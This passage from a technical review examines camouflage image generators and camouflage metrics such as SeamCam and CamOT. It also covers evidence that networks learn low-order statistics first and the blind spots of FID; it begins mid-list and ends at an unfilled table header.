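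3. FreeCam makes a blurred colour version of the object and a greyscale version that keeps only fine texture, and converts both into CLIP features.
4. A diffusion model paints the background, guided by a text naming the environment and by those features.
5. FreeCam copies the object's original pixels back into the picture.

LCG-Net moves the object's moments towards those of a fixed background, whereas FreeCam keeps the object fixed and generates a background that resembles it. The two regions may end up equally similar either way, but FreeCam preserves all of the object's contours and markings. A recogniser that relies on the object's own pixels therefore loses only the contrast at the edge and any clues from the original scene. FreeCam's match is also looser, because it guides the generator towards similar colour and texture without setting the background's mean or covariance to particular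 values.

The reversal also matters in practice, because someone who wants to hide an object in an existing place can usually alter the object but not the place. FreeCam and LAKE-RED produce pictures in which the object is hard to see. These pictures are fine for training data but wouldn't help hide a real object where it stands.

The newer pictures look more realistic. Wang and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. AdaIN, LCG-Net and the method of Zhang and colleagues all scored between 126 and 131, while LAKE-RED scored 64. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor scores partly to badly distorted objects. This score doesn't measure camouflage, though, because a realistic picture can show a clearly visible animal.

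### Scores based on similarity

*The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (Lamdouar, Xie and Zisserman, 2023) proposes three scores intended to measure how well an animal is camouflaged. All three require a mask marking the animal's pixels, and they compare the animal only with its immediate surroundings.

- The reconstruction score replaces each patch of 7 × 7 pixels in the animal with the most similar patch from the surroundings. It is the share of the animal's pixels that come out roughly right. The comparison uses raw colours and no network.
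- The boundary score runs a contour detector on the picture and checks the contours near the animal's edge against the true outline. The worse they agree, the better the camouflage.
- The intra-image Fréchet distance compares features of the animal with features of its surroundings, taken from early layers of a classification network called Inception.

The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances, so it measures how well an object's feature moments match those of its background. Lamdouar and colleagues checked all three scores against human data from two sources. CHAMELEON contains 76 photographs of camouflaged animals, which people had rated for the quality of the camouflage. The second source was a set of 36 scenes with box-shaped objects that an earlier program had textured to match the scene, along with the time people took to find the box. The table gives Kendall's tau,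 which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | Animal photographs | Textured boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Boundary | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Reconstruction and boundary combined | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.10 | −0.17 |

Lamdouar and colleagues learned very little from matching moments about how hard the objects were to see. They suggest that the boxes all match their backgrounds so well that the remaining differences in similarity hardly matter. The reconstruction score supports this, since the boxes average 0.894, the highest of any dataset they measured. By Fréchet distance, however, the boxes match worst of all. The squared distance averages 6.2 for the boxes and between 0.7 and 2.5 for the sets of real animals. Whether an object resembles its background evidently depends a lot on which features one compares.

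The combined score looks much better, reaching 0.42 on the photographs. This is surprising because it is a weighted average of two scores that each have almost no relation to the ratings, although their errors could cancel. However, Lamdouar and colleagues chose the weight using 15 of the photographs, which left only 61 for the test. On the boxes, the combined score was no better than the boundary score alone.

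The boundary score is flawed too, because it counts stray contours as camouflage. Yang and colleagues used it to test the parts of FreeCam. Without guidance, the diffusion model's pictures scored 0.24. Choosing a suitable environment raised this to 0.64, guidance from the object's colour and texture to 0.76, and both together to 0.80. With a stronger diffusion model, FreeCam scored 0.82 on objects taken from camouflage photographs. Lamdouar and colleagues measured an average of only 0.43 for real camouflaged animals in COD10K, a standard collection of such photographs. FreeCam seems unlikely to hide outlines that much better than evolution does. Busy generated textures may produce extra contours near the edge, or the two teams may have computed the score differently.

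*Camouflage Anything* (Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) introduced another similarity score, CamOT. It describes the object's features with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. A second mixture describes the background at the object's boundary. CamOT uses optimal transport to compare the two mixtures and gives similar mixtures a high score. A mixture can represent an animal's brown patches and white patches as two clusters, whereas a single Gaussian would be centred somewhere between them. CamOT can therefore detect differences that the overall mean and covariance miss. But it still pools features, so it doesn't record how they are arranged.

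Similarity to the background can also affect how researchers score programs that find camouflaged objects. *Context-measure* (2025) criticises the usual scores for comparing only the predicted mask with the true one, regardless of how well the scene hides the object. Its alternative accounts for the surroundings by rebuilding the object from them and comparing colours pixel by pixel.

### SeamCam, a score based on finding the animal

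Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues (2026), in *SeamCam*, dispense with comparing object and background. They define good camouflage as camouflage that makes an animal hard to locate even for a searcher who knows what kind of animal it is. Their score, also called SeamCam, works as follows:

1. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text names, receives the picture and the animal's name and proposes boxes that may contain it.
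2. SeamCam keeps up to seven boxes. Each must match the name fairly well, but a detection confidence of 10% is enough, because camouflage tends to lower the confidence of correct detections.
3. SAM-2, a segmentation model, converts each box into a mask.
4. SeamCam joins the masks in every possible combination, of which there are at most 127, and measures how well each combination overlaps with the animal's true mask.
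5. The score is 1 minus the best overlap, so a high score means good camouflage.

Overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. Suppose an animal covers 100 pixels. One proposed mask covers 40 of them and nothing else, so its overlap is 0.40. A second covers 30 other pixels of the animal and 20 of the background, so its overlap is 30/120 = 0.25. Together, the two masks cover 70 pixels of the animal and 20 of the background, which raises the overlap to 70/120, or 0.58. A third mask covers a rock of 50 pixels. Adding it would reduce the overlap to 70/170 = 0.41, so the best combination leaves it out. The SeamCam score is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

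SeamCam chooses the best combination of proposals using the true mask, which a real searcher would not have. The best overlap is therefore an upper limit on what a searcher could recover from the same proposals.

To test the score, Karimi Monsefi and colleagues showed 94 people pairs of pictures of the same kind of animal and asked which was better camouflaged. They collected 2,390 comparisons covering 20 kinds of animal, took the majority answer for each pair, and checked whether the metric gave that picture the higher score. SeamCam matched the majority in 78.82% of cases and CamOT in 54.07%, where guessing would achieve 50%. (In the appendix, CamOT's figure is 53.89%, and 2,290 pairs remained after ties and pairs with too few answers were excluded.) Only one of the two metrics matched the majority on 1,092 pairs, and it was SeamCam on 833 of them.

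One of their examples is a polar bear whose colour and lighting resemble those of the background. CamOT gives it a high camouflage score, although the bear is plainly visible. The opposite error is also possible, because many animals have high-contrast markings that break up their outline (disruptive colouration). These markings can make an animal hard to find even though they make its features differ from the background's. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues show three such animals, with SeamCam scores of 0.63, 0.85 and 1.0.

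They also claim that SeamCam's lead over CamOT is largest for animals that often have disruptive markings, such as butterflies, spiders and lizards. Their results for each kind of animal don't support this, because the largest gaps are for fish, sea horses and cats. The argument that similarity scores undervalue disruptive colouration is plausible, but so far the only support for it is reasoning and a few pictures.

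The result also calls for caution because the researchers tested their own metric and tuned its settings on 100 pairs from the same human study. The tuning can't explain much of the gap, since even if SeamCam got all 100 right, it would still score about 78% on the remaining pairs. Replacing the detector and segmentation model with three alternatives gave scores between 77.5% and 79.7%, so the result doesn't depend on one particular network. The paper is less clear about what the participants judged. The main text says they chose the picture in which the animal was harder to find, but the appendix gives the question as "Which image is more camouflaged?" People could answer the appendix's question by judging how similar the animal looks to its surroundings, which should have favoured CamOT and makes its poor result more striking.

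The more serious reservation is that SeamCam is given the animal's name and CamOT isn't. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues report no test of SeamCam without the name, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead comes from the name, from powerful modern detectors, or from abandoning feature similarity. An anomaly detector usually isn't given the name of what it should find. If it only looks for unusual features, it might miss a bear that Grounding DINO finds easily when prompted with the word "bear".

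The name could cause errors too. If Grounding DINO doesn't recognize the name of a rare species, it will fail to find the animal, and SeamCam will count the failure as camouflage. The human study would probably not reveal this, because both pictures in a pair showed the same kind of animal.

The study also doesn't rule out that similarity helps hide things. Apart from attention checks, every picture showed a camouflaged animal, so most animals presumably resembled their backgrounds to some degree. CamOT could not identify which of two such animals was harder to find, but it might distinguish a camouflaged animal from one on a contrasting background.

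SeamCam and CamOT also rank camouflage generators differently. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues applied six generators to 1,521 photographs of clearly visible animals. Three were general programs for filling in missing parts of an image (TFill, LDM and RePaint), and one was a diffusion model they had trained using SeamCam.

| Generator | CamOT | SeamCam |
|---|---|---|
| LCG-Net | 0.426 | 0.295 |
| TFill | 0.507 | 0.357 |
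| LDM | 0.375 | 0.347 |
| RePaint | 0.393 | 0.350 |
| LAKE-RED | 0.397 | 0.364 |
| Diffusion model trained with SeamCam | 0.414 | 0.381 |

LCG-Net, which explicitly matches local means and standard deviations, has the second-highest similarity score, yet the animals in its images are the easiest to find. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that an object can closely match its background's statistics and still be easy to recognise.

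The last row of the table is partly circular because Karimi Monsefi and colleagues also used SeamCam to select that model's training images. They trained the model on pairs of images to prefer a real photograph of a camouflaged animal to a generated one. For each animal, they generated 12 candidates and used the one that SeamCam rated best hidden as the image to reject. When they selected candidates with CamOT instead, the trained model had a higher CamOT score (0.435) but a lower SeamCam score (0.300). They call the higher CamOT score reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to raise the score without improving the camouflage. But its SeamCam score was still better than that of a model trained on randomly selected candidates (0.257), so similarity was somewhat useful for selecting them.

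An independent test supports the SeamCam-trained model. It used DGNet, a network trained to find camouflaged objects, which had no part in the model's training. DGNet's masks overlapped the true ones by an average of 0.75 on LAKE-RED's pictures, 0.64 on TFill's and 0.52 on the SeamCam-trained model's. DGNet still recovered a good part of the typical animal in the SeamCam-trained model's pictures. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues give no DGNet result for the CamOT-trained model, which would have been the most useful comparison.

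### Programs that find camouflaged objects

Feature statistics can also help to find a camouflaged object. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Deep Texture-Aware Features for Camouflaged Object Detection* that an animal's texture is rarely quite the same as its background's, and they train a network to amplify the difference.

Ren and colleagues' network multiplies every pair of features at each position of the image. If the features at a position are 2 and 3, the products are 4, 6 and 9. These products are that position's contribution to a Gram matrix. Ren and colleagues call them a covariance matrix, but this step doesn't subtract the mean or average anything. The next layer combines the products from neighbouring positions with learned weights, which produces something like a local Gram matrix.

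The network uses these products to compute a scale and a shift for each position, then applies them to the normalised features. AdaIN also scales and shifts normalised features, but it uses the statistics of a style image to make two images alike, whereas Ren and colleagues train their scales and shifts to make object and background different. A loss compares the scale vectors of every two positions, and does the same for their shift vectors. It pushes the cosine similarity towards 1 if both positions belong to the object or both to the background, and towards −1 otherwise. A similar loss on small patches across the object's edge sharpens the outline.

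They tested the network on 2,026 photographs from COD10K, using the weighted F-measure, which is 1 for a perfect mask and falls with missed or wrongly included pixels. The network scored 0.583 without the texture module, 0.618 with it, and 0.629 when the edge loss was also added. SINet, the best earlier method in their comparison, scored 0.551. The texture module adds layers and a training loss as well as products of features, so the experiment doesn't show how much the products contribute.

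This success doesn't mean that second-order statistics would reveal an object whose moments match exactly. Natural camouflage leaves differences that a network can exploit, and Ren and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of photographs with hand-drawn masks. The products also add no information to the features at the same position, but they make relations between channels easier for later layers to use.

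*Shift the Lens* (Du, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares a picture with a library of environments to identify the background, and treats what remains as the object, rather than looking for differences within the picture. It needs no hand-drawn masks, and on COD10K it improved on other methods that don't need them by more than 10% on average. An object that resembles its immediate surroundings could still differ from everything in the library.

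General-purpose networks have more difficulty. *Multi modal Segment Anything Model for Camouflaged Scene Segmentation* (2025) notes that even SAM, the predecessor of SAM-2, performs poorly on camouflaged objects despite its very large training set. Yang and colleagues tested two general object detectors, YOLOv10-X and Grounding DINO, on photographs before and after FreeCam replaced the background. The table shows the share of objects that each detector located with an overlap of at least 0.5.

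| Objects | YOLOv10-X, original | YOLOv10-X, FreeCam | Grounding DINO, original | Grounding DINO, FreeCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already camouflaged | 0.359 | 0.217 | 0.861 | 0.498 |
| Visually prominent | 0.700 | 0.578 | 0.713 | 0.656 |
| Everyday objects | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.782 | 0.715 |

Both detectors found fewer objects in every group, but they still found about half or more, except for YOLOv10-X on the already camouflaged objects. The share located with an overlap of at least 0.75 fell further. Across all objects, it dropped from 0.614 to 0.383 for YOLOv10-X and from 0.712 to 0.420 for Grounding DINO. FreeCam thus made objects harder to find and their edges harder to locate exactly. A few other measures rose slightly, including one of Grounding DINO's precision scores for everyday objects. Yang and colleagues warn against treating these results alone as proof of good camouflage.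 A new background also removes familiar context, such as the road around a car, and may contain artefacts. Some of the decline could come from those changes rather than from the similarity in colour and texture between object and background.

FreeCam often fails to hide people, or aircraft seen from above, even when the new background suits them in colour and texture. Yang and colleagues explain that changing the background cannot hide an object whose shape makes it stand out.

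Researchers disagree about how to interpret a finder's score on generated pictures. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues regard DGNet's low overlap as a sign of good camouflage. Wang and colleagues ran a similar network, ZoomNet, on pictures from their own generator and three others. It found the objects most accurately in their own generator's pictures, which they present as an advantage because it indicates that the objects kept their shape. Both interpretations can be right, since a finder may fail because the object blends in, or because the generator has distorted the object or moved it away from the position marked by the mask. FreeCam rules out the second explanation by copying the original pixels back, but with a method that repaints the object, such as LCG-Net, someone has to check that the picture still contains an object.

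## Images edited to carry another class's mean and covariance

Camouflage programs change many things about a picture at once, so it is hard to tell how much of their effect comes from matched statistics. In a more controlled test, Belrose and colleagues used a formula to give photographs of one class, such as aeroplanes, the mean and covariance of another, such as trucks, while changing the photographs as little as possible. Early in training, image classifiers classified the edited photographs as trucks much more often than chance, but by the end of training they mostly didn't.

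This test matches the moments of pixels across all images of a class, not those of hidden features, so it provides weaker evidence about detectors that use hidden features. Suppose a pixel, after its mean is subtracted, is −1 or 1 with equal probability in one class. In another class, it is −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each, and 0 otherwise. In both classes, the pixel has mean 0 and variance 1. If the network's next step sets negative values to zero, the mean becomes 0.5 in the first class and 0.25 in the second. Two classes with the same pixel mean and covariance can therefore have different feature means.

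*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) traced this process through small trained networks. On handwritten digits, the inner layers worked mostly with means and covariances, while the first layer also extracted higher-order statistics from the pixels. A detector that stores only the mean and covariance of hidden features can therefore respond to higher-order properties of the image, so matching the mean and covariance of the pixels may not fool it.

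### How average loss depends on moments

Belrose and colleagues start from a Taylor expansion, which rebuilds a function near a point from its derivatives there. For a single pixel x with mean m, and a network whose loss is L(x),

average of L(x) = L(m) + ½ L″(m) · v + ⅙ L‴(m) · s + …

where v is the variance and s is the third central moment, the average of (x − m)³. The first derivative drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero. An image with many pixels has the same kind of sum, with one term for every central moment, including the covariance of every pair of pixels. Each term multiplies a moment by the matching derivative of the loss at the mean image and divides by a factorial.

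If the terms beyond second order are negligible, two datasets with the same mean and covariance give the same average loss. For instance, the average losses on the independent and product sources from the first section would differ only from the third-order term onwards.

The expansion also suggests that networks learn low-order statistics first. With pixel values between 0 and 1, higher-order moments tend to be smaller, although there are more of them, and the factorials shrink their terms further. The low-order terms should therefore dominate at the start of training. Training then changes the derivatives to suit the data, which lets the higher-order terms grow, probably second order before third. This argument is plausible but not a proof. It assumes that the derivatives are reasonably well-behaved at the start, and the common step of setting negative values to zero has no derivative at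 zero, though smooth functions can approximate it closely.

Belrose and colleagues derive two criteria for whether a network uses only statistics up to a given order:

- Grafting: if images of class A receive those statistics from class B, the network should classify them as B.
- Deleting: if images keep those statistics and lose all higher-order structure, the network should classify them as well as before.

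### Grafting by optimal transport

Many transformations would give aeroplanes the mean and covariance of trucks. Belrose and colleagues chose the one that moves the images the least, in average squared distance. With means m_A and m_B and covariance matrices C_A and C_B, it is

T(x) = M(x − m_A) + m_B

M = (√C_A)⁻¹ · √(√C_A · C_B · √C_A) · (√C_A)⁻¹

This is the optimal transport map between two Gaussians. It gives the images exactly the required mean and covariance even if neither class is Gaussian. The images move by an average squared distance equal to the squared Fréchet distance from the first section. Whitening and colouring would match the same mean and covariance but generally alter the images more.

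For one pixel, M is the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose the pixel has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 among aeroplanes, and mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2 among trucks. An aeroplane value of 0.4 becomes 2 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8. A value of 0.55 becomes 1.1, which is brighter than white, so the formula can produce invalid pixel values. In a full image, each new pixel is a weighted sum of all the old ones, so the edit can carry information from one part of the picture to another. Whitening and colouring inside a style transfer network cannot do this. Ten classes require 90 such maps, one for each ordered pair.

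A gentler edit, coordinatewise quantile normalisation, treats every pixel position and colour separately. If a pixel's red value is at the 80th percentile for dogs at that position, the edit replaces it with the 80th-percentile value for goldfish. Each pixel then has the target class's full distribution of values, but the correlations between pixels change little. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, a Pekinese on a lawn acquires reddish fur and slightly darker grass but is still obviously a dog.

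### Samples that keep only the chosen moments

For the deleting test, Belrose and colleagues generated new images from the statistics alone. They drew the images from the maximum-entropy distribution with the required moments, which is Gaussian if only the mean and covariance are fixed.

Since a Gaussian also produces impossible pixel values, they made another version that keeps every pixel within range. They had no formula for that distribution, so they adjusted a set of images step by step until its statistics matched, while maximising an estimate of its entropy. For a first-order version, they drew each pixel independently from the values it takes in the class.

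The second-order samples made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are clearly recognisable as digits. Those made from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View, are harder to make out, and those made from CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes, birds or trucks. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so the class mean and covariance capture much of their shape. The animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 appear in many positions and poses, so averaging over them loses most of their shape.

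### Accuracy during training

Belrose and colleagues trained the classifiers only on real images, for 65,536 steps of 128 images each, or about 168 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Their main networks were ConvNeXt V2, which is convolutional, and Swin V2, a transformer that compares patches of the image with one another. They added RegNet-Y, another convolutional network, to check that the results did not depend on one training recipe. At intervals they tested the networks on edited images and counted an answer as correct if it named the target class. Random guessing would score 10%, and a network that always recognised the original object would score 0%.

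On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of all the networks rose well above the 10% expected by chance. On images edited by optimal transport, ConvNeXt V2 peaked above 40% around step 1,024, less than three passes through the training set. Quantile normalisation also worked from roughly step 16 to step 4,096, peaking at step 512. Accuracy then declined, often below chance.

A network that recognises the original would be expected to score below 10%. If it named the original class half the time and spread its other answers evenly over the remaining nine, it would score 5.6%. But the score counts only answers that name the target, so it doesn't show how often the network was right about the original. Some late answers could be reactions to images that look strange because of their impossible pixel values.

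In the deleting test, accuracy rose and fell in a similar way, peaking earlier and lower on first-order samples than on second-order samples. On some datasets, some networks briefly classified images of independent random pixels more accurately than real images, which suggests that their early rules are crude.

The effect varied more by dataset than by network, and model size hardly changed the curves. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, accuracy fell only modestly late in training, probably because the samples look so realistic. On SVHN, no network beat chance on first-order samples. Belrose and colleagues suggest this is because house numbers come in so many colours and fonts that average pixel values carry little information about the digit.

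They also built CIFARNet, a set of 200,000 photographs at 64 × 64 pixels in ten classes resembling those of CIFAR-10. The curves had the same general shape, with somewhat lower peaks on second-order samples. The evidence is limited to small images because the covariance matrix grows with the fourth power of image width. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, it would have about 22.7 billion entries.

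### Training on approximations of the data

Belrose and colleagues reversed the design of an earlier experiment in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022). Refinetti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on artificial versions of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the real images. The table shows how long training on each version worked as well as training on the real data.

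| Training images | What they reproduce | Steps with the same accuracy as real training images |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one Gaussian per class | mean and covariance | about 50 |
| Images from one generative adversarial network per class | mean, covariance and some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model, labelled by another network | higher-order statistics more accurately | about 2,000 |

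For the first 50 steps, then, the network learned nothing useful from real photographs that it could not have learned from each class's mean and covariance. It used low-order statistics first, a tendency Refinetti and colleagues call the distributional simplicity bias. They found the same order in four other networks, including a transformer.

The 50 steps here are consistent with the peak near step 1,024 on edited images, because a network can start to benefit from higher-order statistics while another class's mean and covariance still influence it strongly. The training also differed, in that Belrose and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps for ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2, which slows early learning.

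Refinetti and colleagues could work out the reason for this order in a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Write d for the difference between the class means and C for the covariance within the classes. As training proceeds, the neuron's weights pass through three stages:

1. They line up with d, so only the means matter.
2. They turn towards C⁻¹d, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to noisy features. If two features have equal mean differences but variances of 4 and 1, and are uncorrelated, the noisier one gets a quarter of the other's weight.
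3. Fourth-order statistics push them towards the best possible boundary.

The boundary is a straight line throughout, so the neuron never learns a more complicated function. It only uses more of the data's statistics to place the line. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), by contrast, a network starts with an essentially linear classifier and then learns more complex ones. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) uses the perceptron to show explicitly how higher-order correlations can improve classification.

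The theory does not carry over directly even to two-layer networks, and it is difficult to separate the effects of orders above the second in experiments. Cumulants are combinations of moments that isolate what each order adds. A Gaussian has no nonzero cumulants above order two, but no distribution has cumulants that stop at order three or any higher finite order. Refinetti and colleagues therefore had to use image generators, whose higher-order statistics are only roughly correct. Even so, networks trained on generated images kept pace with the network trained on real data for longer than expected if every third-order statistic mattered. The researchers suspect that only some of the higher-order information is relevant at that stage of training.

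### Word frequencies as moments

The same statistics can be computed for text. Suppose a program represents each position in a sentence by a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token there, where a token is a word or part of a word. The product of the entry for "the" at position one and the entry for "cat" at position two is 1 if the sentence begins "the cat" and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of that opening. Belrose and colleagues prove that all moments of this representation are frequencies of token combinations, known as n-grams. The means are the frequencies of single tokens, and the average products of two entries are the frequencies of pairs.

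They tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and copies saved throughout training. The test texts were random sequences with the same frequencies of single tokens, or of neighbouring pairs, as the training data. Pythia's predictions of these texts improved until somewhere between about steps 64 and 256, then got worse until about step 1,024. Unlike the image classifiers, the models then improved again and eventually did better than they had before the decline. Late in training, the largest model's predictions improved as it read further into each sequence, which suggests it was working out the frequencies from the text it had already read. Smaller models got worse again towards the end of training.

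*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training, cites evidence from Chang and Bergen (2025) that early in training, language models form a subnetwork for predicting word pairs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that controlled changes to training data would provide the strongest evidence of how data statistics shape a model's abilities, but that researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

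### Tests and rival explanations since 2025

Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found the same order in a network that generates images. They trained it to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did this equally well on real pictures and on samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on real pictures. They also proved, for a simplified model, that learning fourth-order structure takes far more examples than learning covariances, unless the two are related.

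Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, separated the statistics differently. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). In image patches that have the same statistics everywhere, the amplitudes determine the covariance between pixels, and the phases carry only higher-order information, such as edges. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first it did about as well on the swapped patches as on normal ones, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, because it had begun to use the phases.

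They also show single pictures that combine the Fourier phases of a bird picture with the amplitudes of a snake picture, and the reverse. Each looks like a noisy version of the picture that supplied the phases. So people can still recognise an object after its picture is given another picture's pairwise statistics.

These findings support the claim that networks learn low-order statistics before high-order ones, but they don't establish why. *Position* raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data are easy to describe with low-order statistics. Training on a dataset where high-order patterns are common and low-order ones are rare could show whether frequency or statistical order determines what networks learn first.

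*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference by the amount of data. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of whatever the model fails to predict. A complicated feature lengthens the description, so it reduces the total only if it improves predictions on enough examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

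### What a trained recogniser can still use

After long training, the networks that Belrose and colleagues tested no longer classify aeroplane images as trucks when the images are edited to have the truck class's pixel mean and covariance. This does not show that the networks would recognise an object whose hidden features were matched, because the edit leaves those features free to differ. The texture experiments with style transfer suggest that matching features within an image can hide an object even from a fully trained network.

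Quirke and Belrose also studied how much a network can learn when classes do not differ in mean and covariance. Their exact formula was poorly suited to this because it left class-specific traces in the range of pixel values and made pictures harder for people to recognise. They instead adjusted the training images directly, penalising differences between the classes' means, differences between their covariances, and departures from the original pictures. The edited images contained almost no class information in their means and covariances, but people could still identify the objects easily. The table gives the difficulty of learning CIFAR-10 before and after this edit, measured as the area under the learning curve.

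| Network | Original images | Means and covariances nearly equalised | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 7.14 | 10.02 | 40% |
| LeNet, an early convolutional network | 5.62 | 8.71 | 55% |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.29 | 14% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.37 | 6% |

The modern networks lost fairly little performance. Some usable second-order information may have survived the edit, which would make the task easier than intended. These networks also trained on the edited images, so the results don't measure how well a recogniser trained on ordinary photographs would handle edited ones.

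Ricci and colleagues found that shared second-order statistics can help a network learn higher-order ones. When they set all amplitudes to one, the small network took much longer to start distinguishing cotton from lace. When they instead gave lace the amplitudes of cotton, it learned much faster, although in both cases the amplitudes contained no information about the class. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on ImageNet photographs in ten broad categories. Natural images have strong coarse waves and weak fine ones, and the strong waves seem to direct the network towards phases worth learning. In a simplified model with flat amplitudes, Ricci and colleagues prove that a single neuron needs at least on the order of N³ examples for N pixels. They conjecture that with natural amplitudes the number grows only slightly faster than N.

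Matched pixel moments may still fool a recogniser that has had little training. Refinetti and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and retrained it on CIFAR-10. It learned faster than a new network but still learned the statistics in the same order, so even a pretrained recogniser may be vulnerable if it is adapted to a new task for only a few dozen steps. Having only a handful of training pictures might carry the same risk. When Refinetti and colleagues trained a perceptron on a few examples from an artificial two-class dataset, it did no better than one trained on Gaussian samples with the same means and covariances, though a perceptron is a single neuron and far simpler than a modern recogniser.

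## A score for generated images that reads only mean and covariance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the most common score for image generators. FID compares the mean and covariance of hidden features rather than pixels, so experiments on it are closer to matching the statistics that an anomaly detector stores. Here, the surroundings are a set of real photographs, and the possible anomaly is a whole set of generated images.

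The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the real images through Inception-v3, a classification network trained on ImageNet. Record 2,048 features for each image, each of them the average of one channel over an 8 × 8 grid.
2. Fit a Gaussian to these vectors by computing their mean and covariance.
3. Do the same for 50,000 generated images.
4. Take the squared Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians, using the formula from the first section.

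A score of zero means that all 2,048 means and all 2,098,176 variances and covariances match, but the images may still look different. Heusel and colleagues left out higher moments for practical reasons.

A low score can mislead in two ways. The mean and covariance may omit a difference that the features contain, or the features may omit a difference that people can see, in which case no statistic of those features would help. An experiment can distinguish these cases by changing only the statistic or only the features. If a richer statistic of the same features detects the difference, the mean and covariance omitted it. If it doesn't, but the same Fréchet distance detects the difference in another network's features, the original features omitted it.

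### Moments that omit a difference

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) use two artificial features to show the fault in comparing only mean and covariance. They compare a round Gaussian with a mixture of four smaller ones, which they move apart step by step without changing the mixture's overall mean or covariance. Their *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) places the four centres at equal distances from the origin, one in each direction along the two axes. If the round Gaussian has variance 1 and the centres are at distance 1, the centres contribute a variance of 0.5 to each feature, so each small Gaussian needs a variance of 0.5 to bring the total to 1. As the mixture splits into four clusters, the Fréchet distance stays at 0, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel, which depends on moments of every order, rises at each step.

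Real Inception features aren't Gaussian either. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three standard tests to the features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and all three rejected a Gaussian with near certainty. This is to be expected, since the network learned to separate 1,000 categories and its features should form clusters. But with so many images, the tests would reject a Gaussian even if the departure from it were slight and harmless, so they don't show how often assuming a Gaussian leads to a wrong conclusion.

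Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, adjusted the pixels of 512 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their Inception features came close to those of ImageNet photographs. The results still look like noise, but they scored better than a separate set of 512 real photographs, with an FID of 24.7 compared with 58.6. Both figures are high because 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. The comparison also favours the noise, because Chen fitted it to the same photographs used as the reference, including their accidental peculiarities.

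Chen's own score, ZID, compares similarities between individual Inception feature vectors. It was 17.2 for the noise and 0.86 for the real photographs, so the features contained information distinguishing the two sets, which the mean and covariance left out.

More data would not solve the problem. Chen also made artificial feature vectors that form two clusters but have the mean and covariance of real ones. With 25,000 vectors in each set, their FID was 2.00, and a second set of real vectors scored 1.99. (These vectors may not correspond to any possible picture.)

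### Features that omit a difference

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) changed which generated images they counted without altering the images themselves. They first found that the parts of a portrait that affect FID most are usually outside the face, on things such as seat belts and bow ties. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so training on it did not require Inception-v3 to learn features for them, and the network responds to accessories instead.

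This suggested a way to lower the score without improving any of the faces. Suppose 10% of real portraits contain a bow tie but only 5% of generated ones do. Counting each generated portrait with a bow tie about 2.1 times makes the shares equal.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues began with a simple version of this idea. They generated images with StyleGAN2 and used Inception-v3 to find the most likely category for each. They then selected images so that every category was as common as in the real set. Across five datasets, FID fell by 8.4% to 11.3%. When they repeated the Fréchet calculation with features from CLIP and SwAV, neither of which was trained to predict ImageNet categories, the distance fell by no more than 3.2%.

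The stronger version matched the features themselves. For most collections, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 candidate images and weighted them to minimise the FID computed from the weighted mean and covariance. They then drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities. The table shows the effect on FID, and how far the Fréchet distance fell for the same selection when they used other networks' features.

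| Images | FID before | FID after | Fall in FID | Fall with ResNet-50 | Fall with SwAV | Fall with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
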